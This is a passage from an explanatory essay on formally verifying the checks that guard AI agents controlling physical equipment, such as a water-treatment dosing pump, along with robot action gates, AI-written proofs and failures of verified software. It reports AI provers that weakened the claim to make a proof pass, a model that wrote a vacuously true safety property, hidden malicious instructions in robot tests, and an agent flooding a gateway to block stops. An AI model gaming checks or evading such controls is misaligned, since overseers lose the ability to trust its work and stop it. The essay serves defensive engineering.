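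The timer has to be in the driver or the pump, because a timer in the gateway would stop if the gateway crashed. The guard also has to allow for the full time until the pump stops. If a permission lasts 60 seconds and the pump takes 3 seconds to stop, the flow can fall for 63 seconds, so the guard must subtract 21 instead of 20. Allowing for the meter's error, the highest rate at a reading of 100 is then 2.96 L/h.

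#### A simple controller in reserve

Lapsed permissions prevent an overdose but leave the water untreated. The *Simplex* architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, uses two controllers. A complex, unverified controller runs the system until one of its commands fails a check, and then a simple, verified controller takes over. The waterworks can use the agent's judgement in normal operation, and only the simple controller and the switch between the two need a proof.

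At the waterworks, the simple controller could set the rate to 0.01 × Q each minute, which adds 1 mg/L at the measured flow. Its rates have to pass the guard too. The inequality 0.01 × Q ≤ 0.04 × (Q − 25) holds only when Q is at least 33.3, so the simple controller has to stop the pump below that flow. VeriPhy also requires its fallback to pass the monitor, and Bohrer and colleagues prove that it always does.

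Every command from the agent must leave the machine in a safe state and the simple controller still able to take over. For example, at a steady 100 m³/h, the simple controller uses 1 L of solution an hour. If the agent has used the full daily limit of 30 L by noon, the simple controller can't run for the rest of the day without exceeding it. The gateway therefore has to reserve enough solution for the remaining hours. At noon that is 12 L, so it should refuse any dose from the agent that would bring the day's total above 18 L.

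If the simple controller runs on the same computer as the gateway, one crash can disable both. A separate controller with its own connection to the flow meter avoids this. It also needs a way to report the volume it has pumped, or the gateway will restart with the wrong daily total.

Official guidance is similar. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and other agencies published guidance on using AI in computer systems that control physical equipment, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies ask operators to keep people responsible for safety and to design the system to fail safely when the AI fails.

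### How long a stop can take

"Stop always available" needs a time limit, and a proof that a program finishes doesn't provide one. The usual method has two parts. Engineers first find an upper bound on how long each task can occupy the processor, from its machine code and a model of the processor. They then work out how long other tasks can delay it. If more urgent tasks can interrupt it, its worst response time R satisfies:

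```
R = C + Σ ⌈R / Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ
```

C is the time the task itself takes to run. Each more urgent task j takes Cⱼ and runs at most once every Tⱼ. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ round up, so ⌈R / Tⱼ⌉ is the maximum number of times task j can start while the first task is waiting or running.

Suppose handling a stop takes 4 ms, and two tasks are more urgent: reading the sensors, which takes 3 ms every 10 ms, and handling the agent's messages, which takes 4 ms every 20 ms. We start with one run of each task, which gives 4 + 3 + 4 = 11 ms. In 11 ms the sensor task can start twice, so the total becomes 4 + 6 + 4 = 14 ms. In 14 ms it still starts only twice, so handling the stop finishes within 14 ms. The formula assumes a single processor, fixed priorities and no waiting for locks. Waiting for a lock that another task holds while it writes to a slow disk would add to the delay.

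The 20 ms figure for the agent's messages can't be taken for granted, because the proofs assume nothing about the agent's behavior, and it could send ten thousand commands a second. If each command triggers 4 ms of work that is more urgent than the stop, the stop may never run. Either the gateway has to limit how often it handles messages, or the operating system has to restrict the message-handling task to a fixed share of processor time. The simplest solution is to make the stop the most urgent task, which reduces its response time to 4 ms.

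VeriPhy detects delays but doesn't prove that they can't happen. On the robot, each cycle took 180 to 220 ms, so Bohrer and colleagues used 220 ms as the limit in the model. If a cycle takes longer, the plant monitor raises an alarm. The program also clears unused memory after every cycle to keep the timing predictable. The proof about the machine code allows the program to quit if it runs out of memory. For a pump, that would be one more reason to let permissions lapse.

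Even 14 ms is short compared with the 3 seconds the pump takes to stop. The waterworks needs a bound on the delay across the whole path, including the network and the motor, but it can measure only the motor's part.

### Gates for AI-driven robots

Researchers have started to build such checks for robots that run on general AI models. *LEASH* (Huang, 2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks with physical robots. The tasks included harmful requests, hazards that appear during the work, and malicious instructions hidden in the surroundings. The models generally had high harm rates.

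LEASH adds three gates, which review the task, each action and each irreversible operation. It reduced harm for all six models and had little effect on how many tasks they completed. An AI model decides at each gate, based on what the robot sees, so the gate can recognize a hand under the kettle, which would be very hard to write as a formula. But nobody can prove that the model will decide correctly, so the gate's guarantee is empirical in Moon and Varshney's terms.

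AuthGuard-R keeps AI out of the authorization decision. A fixed program checks every action against a signed mission, which names the robot, the permitted actions and objects, the area, the numerical limits and a time window. In preliminary tests, AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 unauthorized actions that the AI planners proposed. Its proofs show, among other things, that the planner can't extend its own mission and that nobody can reuse an old one.

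According to the paper, these proofs don't cover software bugs or errors in perception or in working out where the robot is. Even if the signature can't be forged, the robot will do the wrong thing if the software that writes the mission picks the wrong object, or if the robot mistakes one room for another. A valid signature also doesn't show that the mission is safe. The proof about combining this check with the separate safety gate takes the gate's model of the world as given, and a flow guard or a stopping distance would go in that model.

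The study *Can Formal Methods Govern AI-Generated Robot Actions?* appeared in August 2026 on the research site where Watson described OpenShell's policy prover. In *SafeTap*, Rodríguez and Sánchez (2026) offer one method for a four-legged robot that takes spoken or written instructions through a language model. A *shield*, a program that a computer derives automatically from a formal specification, guards the robot's commands in real time. Engineers do not have to write the shield or prove it correct by hand, but the specification still has to describe the robot's surroundings correctly.

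### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

The pump's guard depends on five assumptions about a pipe, but some researchers hope to prove much broader claims. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that proofs are the only path to controllable advanced AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a formal safety specification, and a verifier that checks that the AI system meets the specification in that model.

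Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of rules for physics, chemistry or biology. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs wouldn't make the landing software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

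Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Predicting exactly whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating years of activity in a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of activity in one very simple cell. Even with a perfect model, someone would need to measure the starting conditions. Mapping a millionth of a human brain took researchers at Google several years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

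One reply to Dickson's post accepts some of the criticism of Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claims but calls it uncharitable because it attacks a much more ambitious proposal than the real one. According to the reply, nobody has to simulate a body to build a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. Other narrow examples in the reply include a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and AI hardware that works only in a certain place or for a limited time.

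The narrower synthesizer is an authorization gateway with a list of forbidden sequences, and the release theorem would apply well to it. But the synthesizer would still release a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list, which is the case Dickson cares about. The reply is right that useful proofs about physical devices are possible, but Dickson is also right that they don't prove the device can't cause harm.

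Dickson does allow for guarantees about "rough approximations" of physical behaviour over short periods. The flow guard and VeriPhy's robot are examples, and I think Dickson undervalues them. The guard's model is crude, but it has to hold for only a minute before a new measurement corrects it. Only one quantity changes, a meter can measure it, and there is a known safe response when the reading looks wrong. Misinformation, another of Dickson's examples, has none of these advantages, because people disagree about what counts as misinformation and nobody can measure its effects within a minute or take it back.

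Dickson doubted that advances in AI would help much before it was too late. AI has already made proofs much easier to produce, and language models wrote most of those for PocketFlow. But finding out how fast the flow can fall at a particular waterworks still takes measurements and someone who knows the pipes.

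## How far down does a proof reach, and how have verified systems failed?

The pump's gateway exists as a design, source code, the machine code compiled from it, and a processor running that machine code. A proof usually covers one of these levels, and it protects the water only if everything below that level behaves as the proof assumes.

### From design to processor

The Tamarin proof about one-use approvals covers only a design, and the gateway's Python code could still behave differently.

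A proof about source code closes that gap but leaves the compiler in the trusted base. AWS's proof about its Dafny engine and seL4's main proof about C are both of this kind. *Keel* (2026) mentions two more projects, bedrock2 and fiat-crypto, in which engineers prove a program correct inside a theorem prover and then print it as C.

The proof must also model the programming language correctly. Suppose a C programmer guards the pump's daily total with the test `if (total + v < total) refuse();`, where both variables are signed integers and `v` is never negative. If integers wrap around when they get too big, the test catches every overflow. But C leaves signed overflow undefined, so a compiler may assume that it never happens and delete the test. A proof that assumes wraparound could therefore be valid but not apply to C.

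CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, comes with a proof in Rocq that deals with most of this. Roughly, its theorem is:

```
for every C program P without undefined behaviour:
    everything that compile(P) can do, P can also do
```

This is a refinement, so the release theorem carries over. If the compiled gateway releases a command, the source program could have released it too, and the source program releases only permitted commands.

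CompCert's theorem ends at assembly language, a readable form of machine instructions. The assembler and linker, which turn assembly into bytes, stay in the trusted base. The compiler for CakeML, the language VeriPhy uses for its robot controller, is proved correct down to the bytes. Its developers also ran the compiler on itself inside the theorem prover HOL4, so the theorem covers the compiler's own machine code.

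Other teams leave the compiler out of the proof and verify the machine code directly. Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues explain in *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* that cryptographers do this because it leaves less to trust and works for hand-written assembly code.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a Lean proof about one complete Linux program for x86, the processor family in most servers. The proof covers the program from when Linux loads it, through the start-up code of the standard C library, until it exits. The start-up code is a large part of the work. For example, the routine it uses to compare two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, compared with 14 instructions and 4 jumps in a simpler library on a simpler processor.

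The theorem allows the program to crash during start-up, but restricts what it can output if it does. A similar theorem about the pump's gateway would guarantee that a crash couldn't release a dose, but not that the stop command would stay available. Leip's proof also assumes a specific processor model and no outside interference with the program.

A proof about machine code applies only to the exact bytes it was written for. If engineers change one line of the gateway and recompile it, they have to redo at least part of the proof. With CompCert or CakeML, they only have to change the proof about the source, because each compiler's theorem covers every program it accepts.

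The processor is the layer below the machine code, and the proof needs a mathematical description of what each of its instructions does. Real chips don't always match such a description. In 1994 a mathematician discovered that Intel's Pentium got some divisions wrong. It computed 4,195,835 / 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. An error like this could affect the pump, because rule 4 of its policy contains a division.

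Lööw, Kumar and colleagues extended CakeML's proofs to this level too in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (2019). They designed a small processor called Silver and proved that it runs the compiled programs correctly. The proof doesn't cover the tools that turn the design into circuits, or the circuits themselves.

| The proof stops at | Example | Still trusted below that level |
|---|---|---|
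| Design | The Tamarin model of one-use approvals | The program's match with the model, the compiler, the processor |
| Source code | AWS's engine in Dafny | The compiler and runtime, the processor |
| Assembly language | A proved C program compiled with CompCert | The assembler and linker, the processor |
| Machine code | Leip's Linux program | The operating system, the processor's match with its description |
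| Processor design | CakeML on Silver | The tools that make the circuits, and the circuits |

Depth isn't everything. A proof that reaches the processor may still cover only a small part of a system, or a property nobody needs.

### AlphaProof Code

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published proofs about the compiled code of libsignal, the reference software for the Signal protocol, which messaging apps such as Signal use to encrypt chats. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the security specifications and a description of the 64-bit Arm instruction set.

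The machine code was about 560 KB, or 140,000 instructions, according to the Russian trade report *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (Antipov, 2026). That is about 46 lines of proof per instruction.

Researchers and several AI models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every specification. Agents then wrote the proofs, and Lean's kernel, the core program that verifies each proof step, checked them against the approved specifications. Finally, agents audited the result and flagged about 1% of it for human review.

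In a comment on Schneier (2026), *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, Clive Robinson asked who would read six million lines. Nobody needs to, because the kernel checks them, but somebody should read the 26,000 trusted lines. By Robinson's estimate of about 350 paperback pages per 10,000 lines, the trusted lines would fill about 900 pages.

The proofs establish ten theorems, according to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*. The guarantees include that a stolen key doesn't expose earlier messages and that a conversation becomes secret again after an attacker has temporarily broken into a device. Tamarin can prove such properties for a protocol's design. Chaudhuri and colleagues say their proofs are the first to connect these properties to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol implementation.

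The proofs cover only part of Signal. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the team linked libsignal into a small command-line program and checked one-to-one sessions and messages. The proofs leave out key generation, group chats, multi-device use, and leaks through timing or power use. They don't directly cover the phone apps, and they assume that the cryptographic building blocks are sound.

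To test the method, the team put two long-fixed bugs back into separate builds. One made the program save an insecure session state, and the other broke the check of a public key when two people reconnected. A proof attempt can fail because the program is wrong or because the prover isn't good enough. The agents ruled out the second explanation by proving that each bug violated one of the security theorems. Two known bugs are a small sample, but they show that those theorems rule out some real bugs.

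The team found no new flaws in the parts of Signal it checked. It did find 15 gaps and errors in an earlier academic analysis of Signal's method for renewing keys, Antipov reports. The SHOLIS engineers also found problems when they proved properties of a specification that two teams had already reviewed.

### What this means for the cost of a gateway

Five people directed the agents for four weeks, or about 20 person-weeks. seL4's proof took at least 11 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of C. The comparison is rough because seL4's proof covers everything in the kernel's specification, while the Signal proofs cover ten chosen properties. DeepMind hasn't disclosed the computing cost, and Google has called the method computationally demanding. Chaudhuri said there was still "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software.

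A smaller project gives a cleaner comparison of verification with and without AI. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude models to help verify part of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. Slides from Lean (2026) report that the project produced 39,000 lines in 27 working days, about four or five times as fast as the estimated five to six months without AI. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight.

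The pump's gateway is much smaller than libsignal. If its core compiled to 2,000 instructions, the proof would be about 93,000 lines long at 46 lines per instruction, which an AI system could plausibly write in days. As Leip points out, the processor description has to be written only once, like the proof checker, and the statements about a particular program are much smaller than the proofs.

Most of the human effort would therefore go into the specification and the measurements it relies on.

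AI-written proofs also bring a new problem, because an agent told to finish a proof may find it easier to change the claim. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, an AI system that wrote proofs for two production cryptographic libraries without changing the code that runs. Some of its early successes turned out to be false. People now set the specifications and the trusted library in advance. Automatic checks reject any change that weakens the claim, adds to the trusted base or breaks another module, but they catch only the kinds of cheating that someone has anticipated.

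AI-written programs need tests as well. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents write security software in SPARK, the language used for SHOLIS, and a prover checks it. Tests then compare the software's results with published test values, connect it to independent software such as OpenSSL, and check whether its timing leaks information. For the pump, the equivalent of the OpenSSL test would be connecting the gateway to the real driver.

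### A verified program under attack

Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes an attack on a program verified in Lean. The blogger deleted all theorems and documentation from a copy of the code so that a Claude agent wouldn't see that it was verified and give up early. The agent then attacked the copy by *fuzzing*, running it on huge numbers of mutated inputs and watching for crashes. Sixteen fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times in about 19 hours. The agent also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on past attacks on zlib.

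It found no memory errors in the verified application code. It did find two flaws elsewhere.

One bug was in the ZIP archive parser, which no proof covered. A 156-byte file can specify a data size of several exabytes. The parser tries to allocate that much memory without checking the size, and crashes. In a gateway, such a crash would also block stop commands.

The other flaw was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps round to 23. The program then tries to read an enormous amount of data into 23 bytes. The pump's 32-bit multiplication had the same kind of fault, but this one was underneath the proof, where no theorem about the application could reveal it.

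The theorem only partly explains the clean result. It is about data that lean-zip itself has compressed, so it doesn't cover a malicious file from somebody else. Lean's type system also rules out many memory errors, even without a proof. A gateway has to expect malicious input, so its theorem should cover every string of bytes the agent could send.

### Earlier studies of verified software

The blog post compares lean-zip with a 2011 result. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and checked whether the compiled versions gave different outputs. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and they found bugs in every compiler they tested.

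Testing found wrong results in CompCert caused by its front end, which reads the C program and had no proof at the time. CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor also omitted a requirement that a certain number fit in 16 bits, so the compiler produced instructions that the processor couldn't represent, though the assembler rejected them. About six processor-years of testing found no wrong code from the proved optimization passes, where the other compilers tested did have bugs.

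*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs, found by reading and testing the code, in three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Eleven were in thin layers of code that connect the verified part to the network, disk or operating system. Three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. The study found none in the protocols that the proofs were mainly about.

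One of the systems, Chapar, relied on the network never delivering the same message twice, but its real network could do so. The same problem would arise if a pump received a duplicate of a dose command that the gateway had sent only once. Fonseca and colleagues also built a test kit for these boundaries that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Testers of a gateway could likewise start with the driver, the storage and the network code.

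### The libcrux dispute

*We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, by the security firm Symbolic Software, concerns libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. On 5 February 2026, Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and two related libraries. One was a 32-bit message counter that wraps round to zero, so the software reuses numbers that must never repeat. Cryspen replied a week later that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" and attributed at least one of the flaws to an unverified wrapper.

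Symbolic Software then examined the verified part and reported three errors. All of them concern ML-KEM, an encryption method designed to withstand quantum computers.

The first error was in the specification of a function that expands a small d-bit number x into a larger one. The standard requires the first formula below, but the specification contained the second, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

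```
standard:        ⌊(3329·x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋
specification:   ⌊(3329·x + 1664) / 2^d⌋
```

Rounding a division by N to the nearest whole number requires adding half of N before dividing. The number 1664 is right for the reverse function, which divides by 3329, and somebody apparently copied it from there. For d = 1 and x = 0, the standard gives 0, but the specification gives 832.

The second error is that the specification of encryption omits a conversion step. In both cases, the program that users run was correct and the specification was wrong, so an attempt to prove that they matched would have failed.

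The third error is the false lemma (a helper statement inside a proof) that numbers between 0 and 4,095 always fit in a single bit.

A working checker would have rejected all three, but Cryspen's build was set to *admit* the modules concerned, so it accepted their proofs without checking them. Symbolic Software searched the whole repository and found no automated process that ever turned on the full check for the slow modules. Yet Cryspen's status page listed the module with the false lemma as fully verified.

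Symbolic Software is one side in a bitter dispute, and Cryspen replied before these three errors were reported, so its reply doesn't address them. Still, the arithmetic in the first error is easy to confirm by hand.

The failures can be sorted by cause:

| | Wrong specification | Unproved code | Faulty trusted base |
|---|---|---|---|
| lean-zip | None reported | The archive parser | Memory allocation in Lean's runtime |
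| CompCert | None reported | The front end | The description of the PowerPC processor |
| Three distributed systems | 3 bugs | 11 bugs | 2 bugs |
| libcrux, February's three errors | 2 errors | A lemma that the build never checked | The build settings that skipped the check |

AWS's replacement engine belongs in the first column because all seven mismatches on live traffic came from its specification. These cases suggest where to look first, though they aren't a random sample, since people report what they happen to look for. No properly working checker in these cases accepted a false statement about the code it had checked.

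### A true theorem about nothing

A proof can also be valid and complete but worthless, if the theorem is true for a reason that has nothing to do with safety. Logicians call such a statement *vacuous*. Here is one for the pump, with rates in tenths of a litre per hour:

```
structure Step where
  sent  : Nat         -- the rate that goes to the pump
  doses : List Nat    -- meant to list every rate sent

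def release (r : Nat) : Step :=
  { sent := r, doses := [] }

theorem doses_ok (r : Nat) :
    ∀ d ∈ (release r).doses, d ≤ 40 := by
  simp [release]
```

The theorem looks like rule 1, since it limits every rate in `doses` to 4 L/h. Lean accepts it because `release` always leaves that list empty, and any claim about every member of an empty list is true. The program still sends the pump whatever rate the agent asked for, even 400 L/h.

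Moon and Varshney let a language model see the code while it wrote the safety property. The model wrote a property about a field that the modelled program always left empty, so the property held trivially and Dafny reported no error.

One remedy is to prove a second statement, that the list isn't always empty:

```
theorem doses_used : ∃ r, (release r).doses ≠ []
```

The statement is false for this program, so the engineer cannot prove it and learns that the first theorem is vacuous. The engineer could also write the safety property about `sent`, the value that reaches the pump, and the proof would then fail at once.

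### Checking a claimed proof

The first question about a proof is whether a machine checked it. A published proof may be an argument on paper about a simplified design. It can be correct and useful, but readers can't rerun it and have to check each step themselves.

If the proof is mechanized, the theorem and its definitions are the part to read. For the pump, `permits` should contain the four rules, and `releases` should describe the signal that leaves the gateway. Testing the definitions on a few values with known answers helps. In libcrux, testing the specification with zero would have revealed the wrong constant. Reading the theorem also shows its limits. For example, lean-zip's theorem covers compression and decompression but not ZIP archives.

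The next step is to list everything the proof takes for granted. In Lean, one command does this:

```
#print axioms release_ok
```

Most Lean proofs use up to three standard axioms, and an unfinished proof shows up as an extra axiom called `sorryAx`. In Dafny, the reader has to look for `assume` statements and outside code that Dafny accepts without proof. In F*, the language of libcrux's proofs, the reader has to look for `admit` and build settings that skip modules.

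Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows that an extra axiom can let Lean prove a false statement. Lean has a shortcut called `native_decide`, which runs compiled code and accepts its answer as part of a proof. In versions up to 4.33.1, if a function for extracting part of a text was given a position far beyond the end, its definition gave an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole original. Ilunga used the shortcut to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem took only a few lines.

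The bug was not in Lean's kernel, and the command above listed the extra axiom. The developers fixed the underlying memory problem within about three hours and the remaining mismatch within five days. A gateway proof that uses `native_decide` has Lean's whole compiler in its trusted base.

A reader can then rerun the proof from scratch, with every module switched on, and give the result to a second checker written by other people. The second checker protects against a bug in the first kernel but not against a bad axiom, because any checker takes the axioms as given.

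The checker matters most in designs like the Airlock, where the agent supplies a proof with every command. Keel explains that in the traditional form of this idea, people have to trust both the checker and the rules of its logic. Keel is a checker with its own correctness proof. It lets the Linux kernel accept small, safe programs that the kernel's usual automatic analysis rejects. It also limits how much work it will do and rejects any proof that would exceed that limit. The pump's gateway would need the same kind of limit, or an agent could keep it busy with an enormous proof while an operator tried to stop the pump.

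The most revealing check is to break the program on purpose and see whether the proof fails. For the pump's gateway, an engineer could make these changes one at a time:

- Raise the limit in the code from 40 to 400.
- Replace `r > 40` with `r ≥ 40`.
- Delete the line that marks an approval as spent.
- Release a dose before recording it.

The first change should break the release theorem, and the second should break only its converse. The last two should break the proofs about approvals and totals. If every proof still passes after one of these changes, the theorems don't cover that part of the program. In the example with the empty list, an engineer could remove every check in the gateway and `doses_ok` would still hold.

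A failed proof isn't conclusive either, since proofs can break for unrelated reasons, as AWS's engineers often saw. DeepMind's version of the test is stronger because it ended in a proof that the damaged program violates the theorem.

Finally, the verified program has to be the one that runs. DeepMind's proofs cover version 0.105.4 of libsignal, compiled for one kind of processor and linked into a test program. Antipov notes that WhatsApp's web version differs from libsignal, so the result doesn't apply to it. The waterworks can compare a hash of the machine code it verified with a hash of the file on the pump's controller. If the proof covers only the source, the waterworks also has to record which compiler and settings it used. Repairs to the trusted base have to reach the running program too. Even after Lean's developers fix the memory flaw in the runtime, a gateway compiled earlier will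 still contain it until somebody builds and installs a new one.
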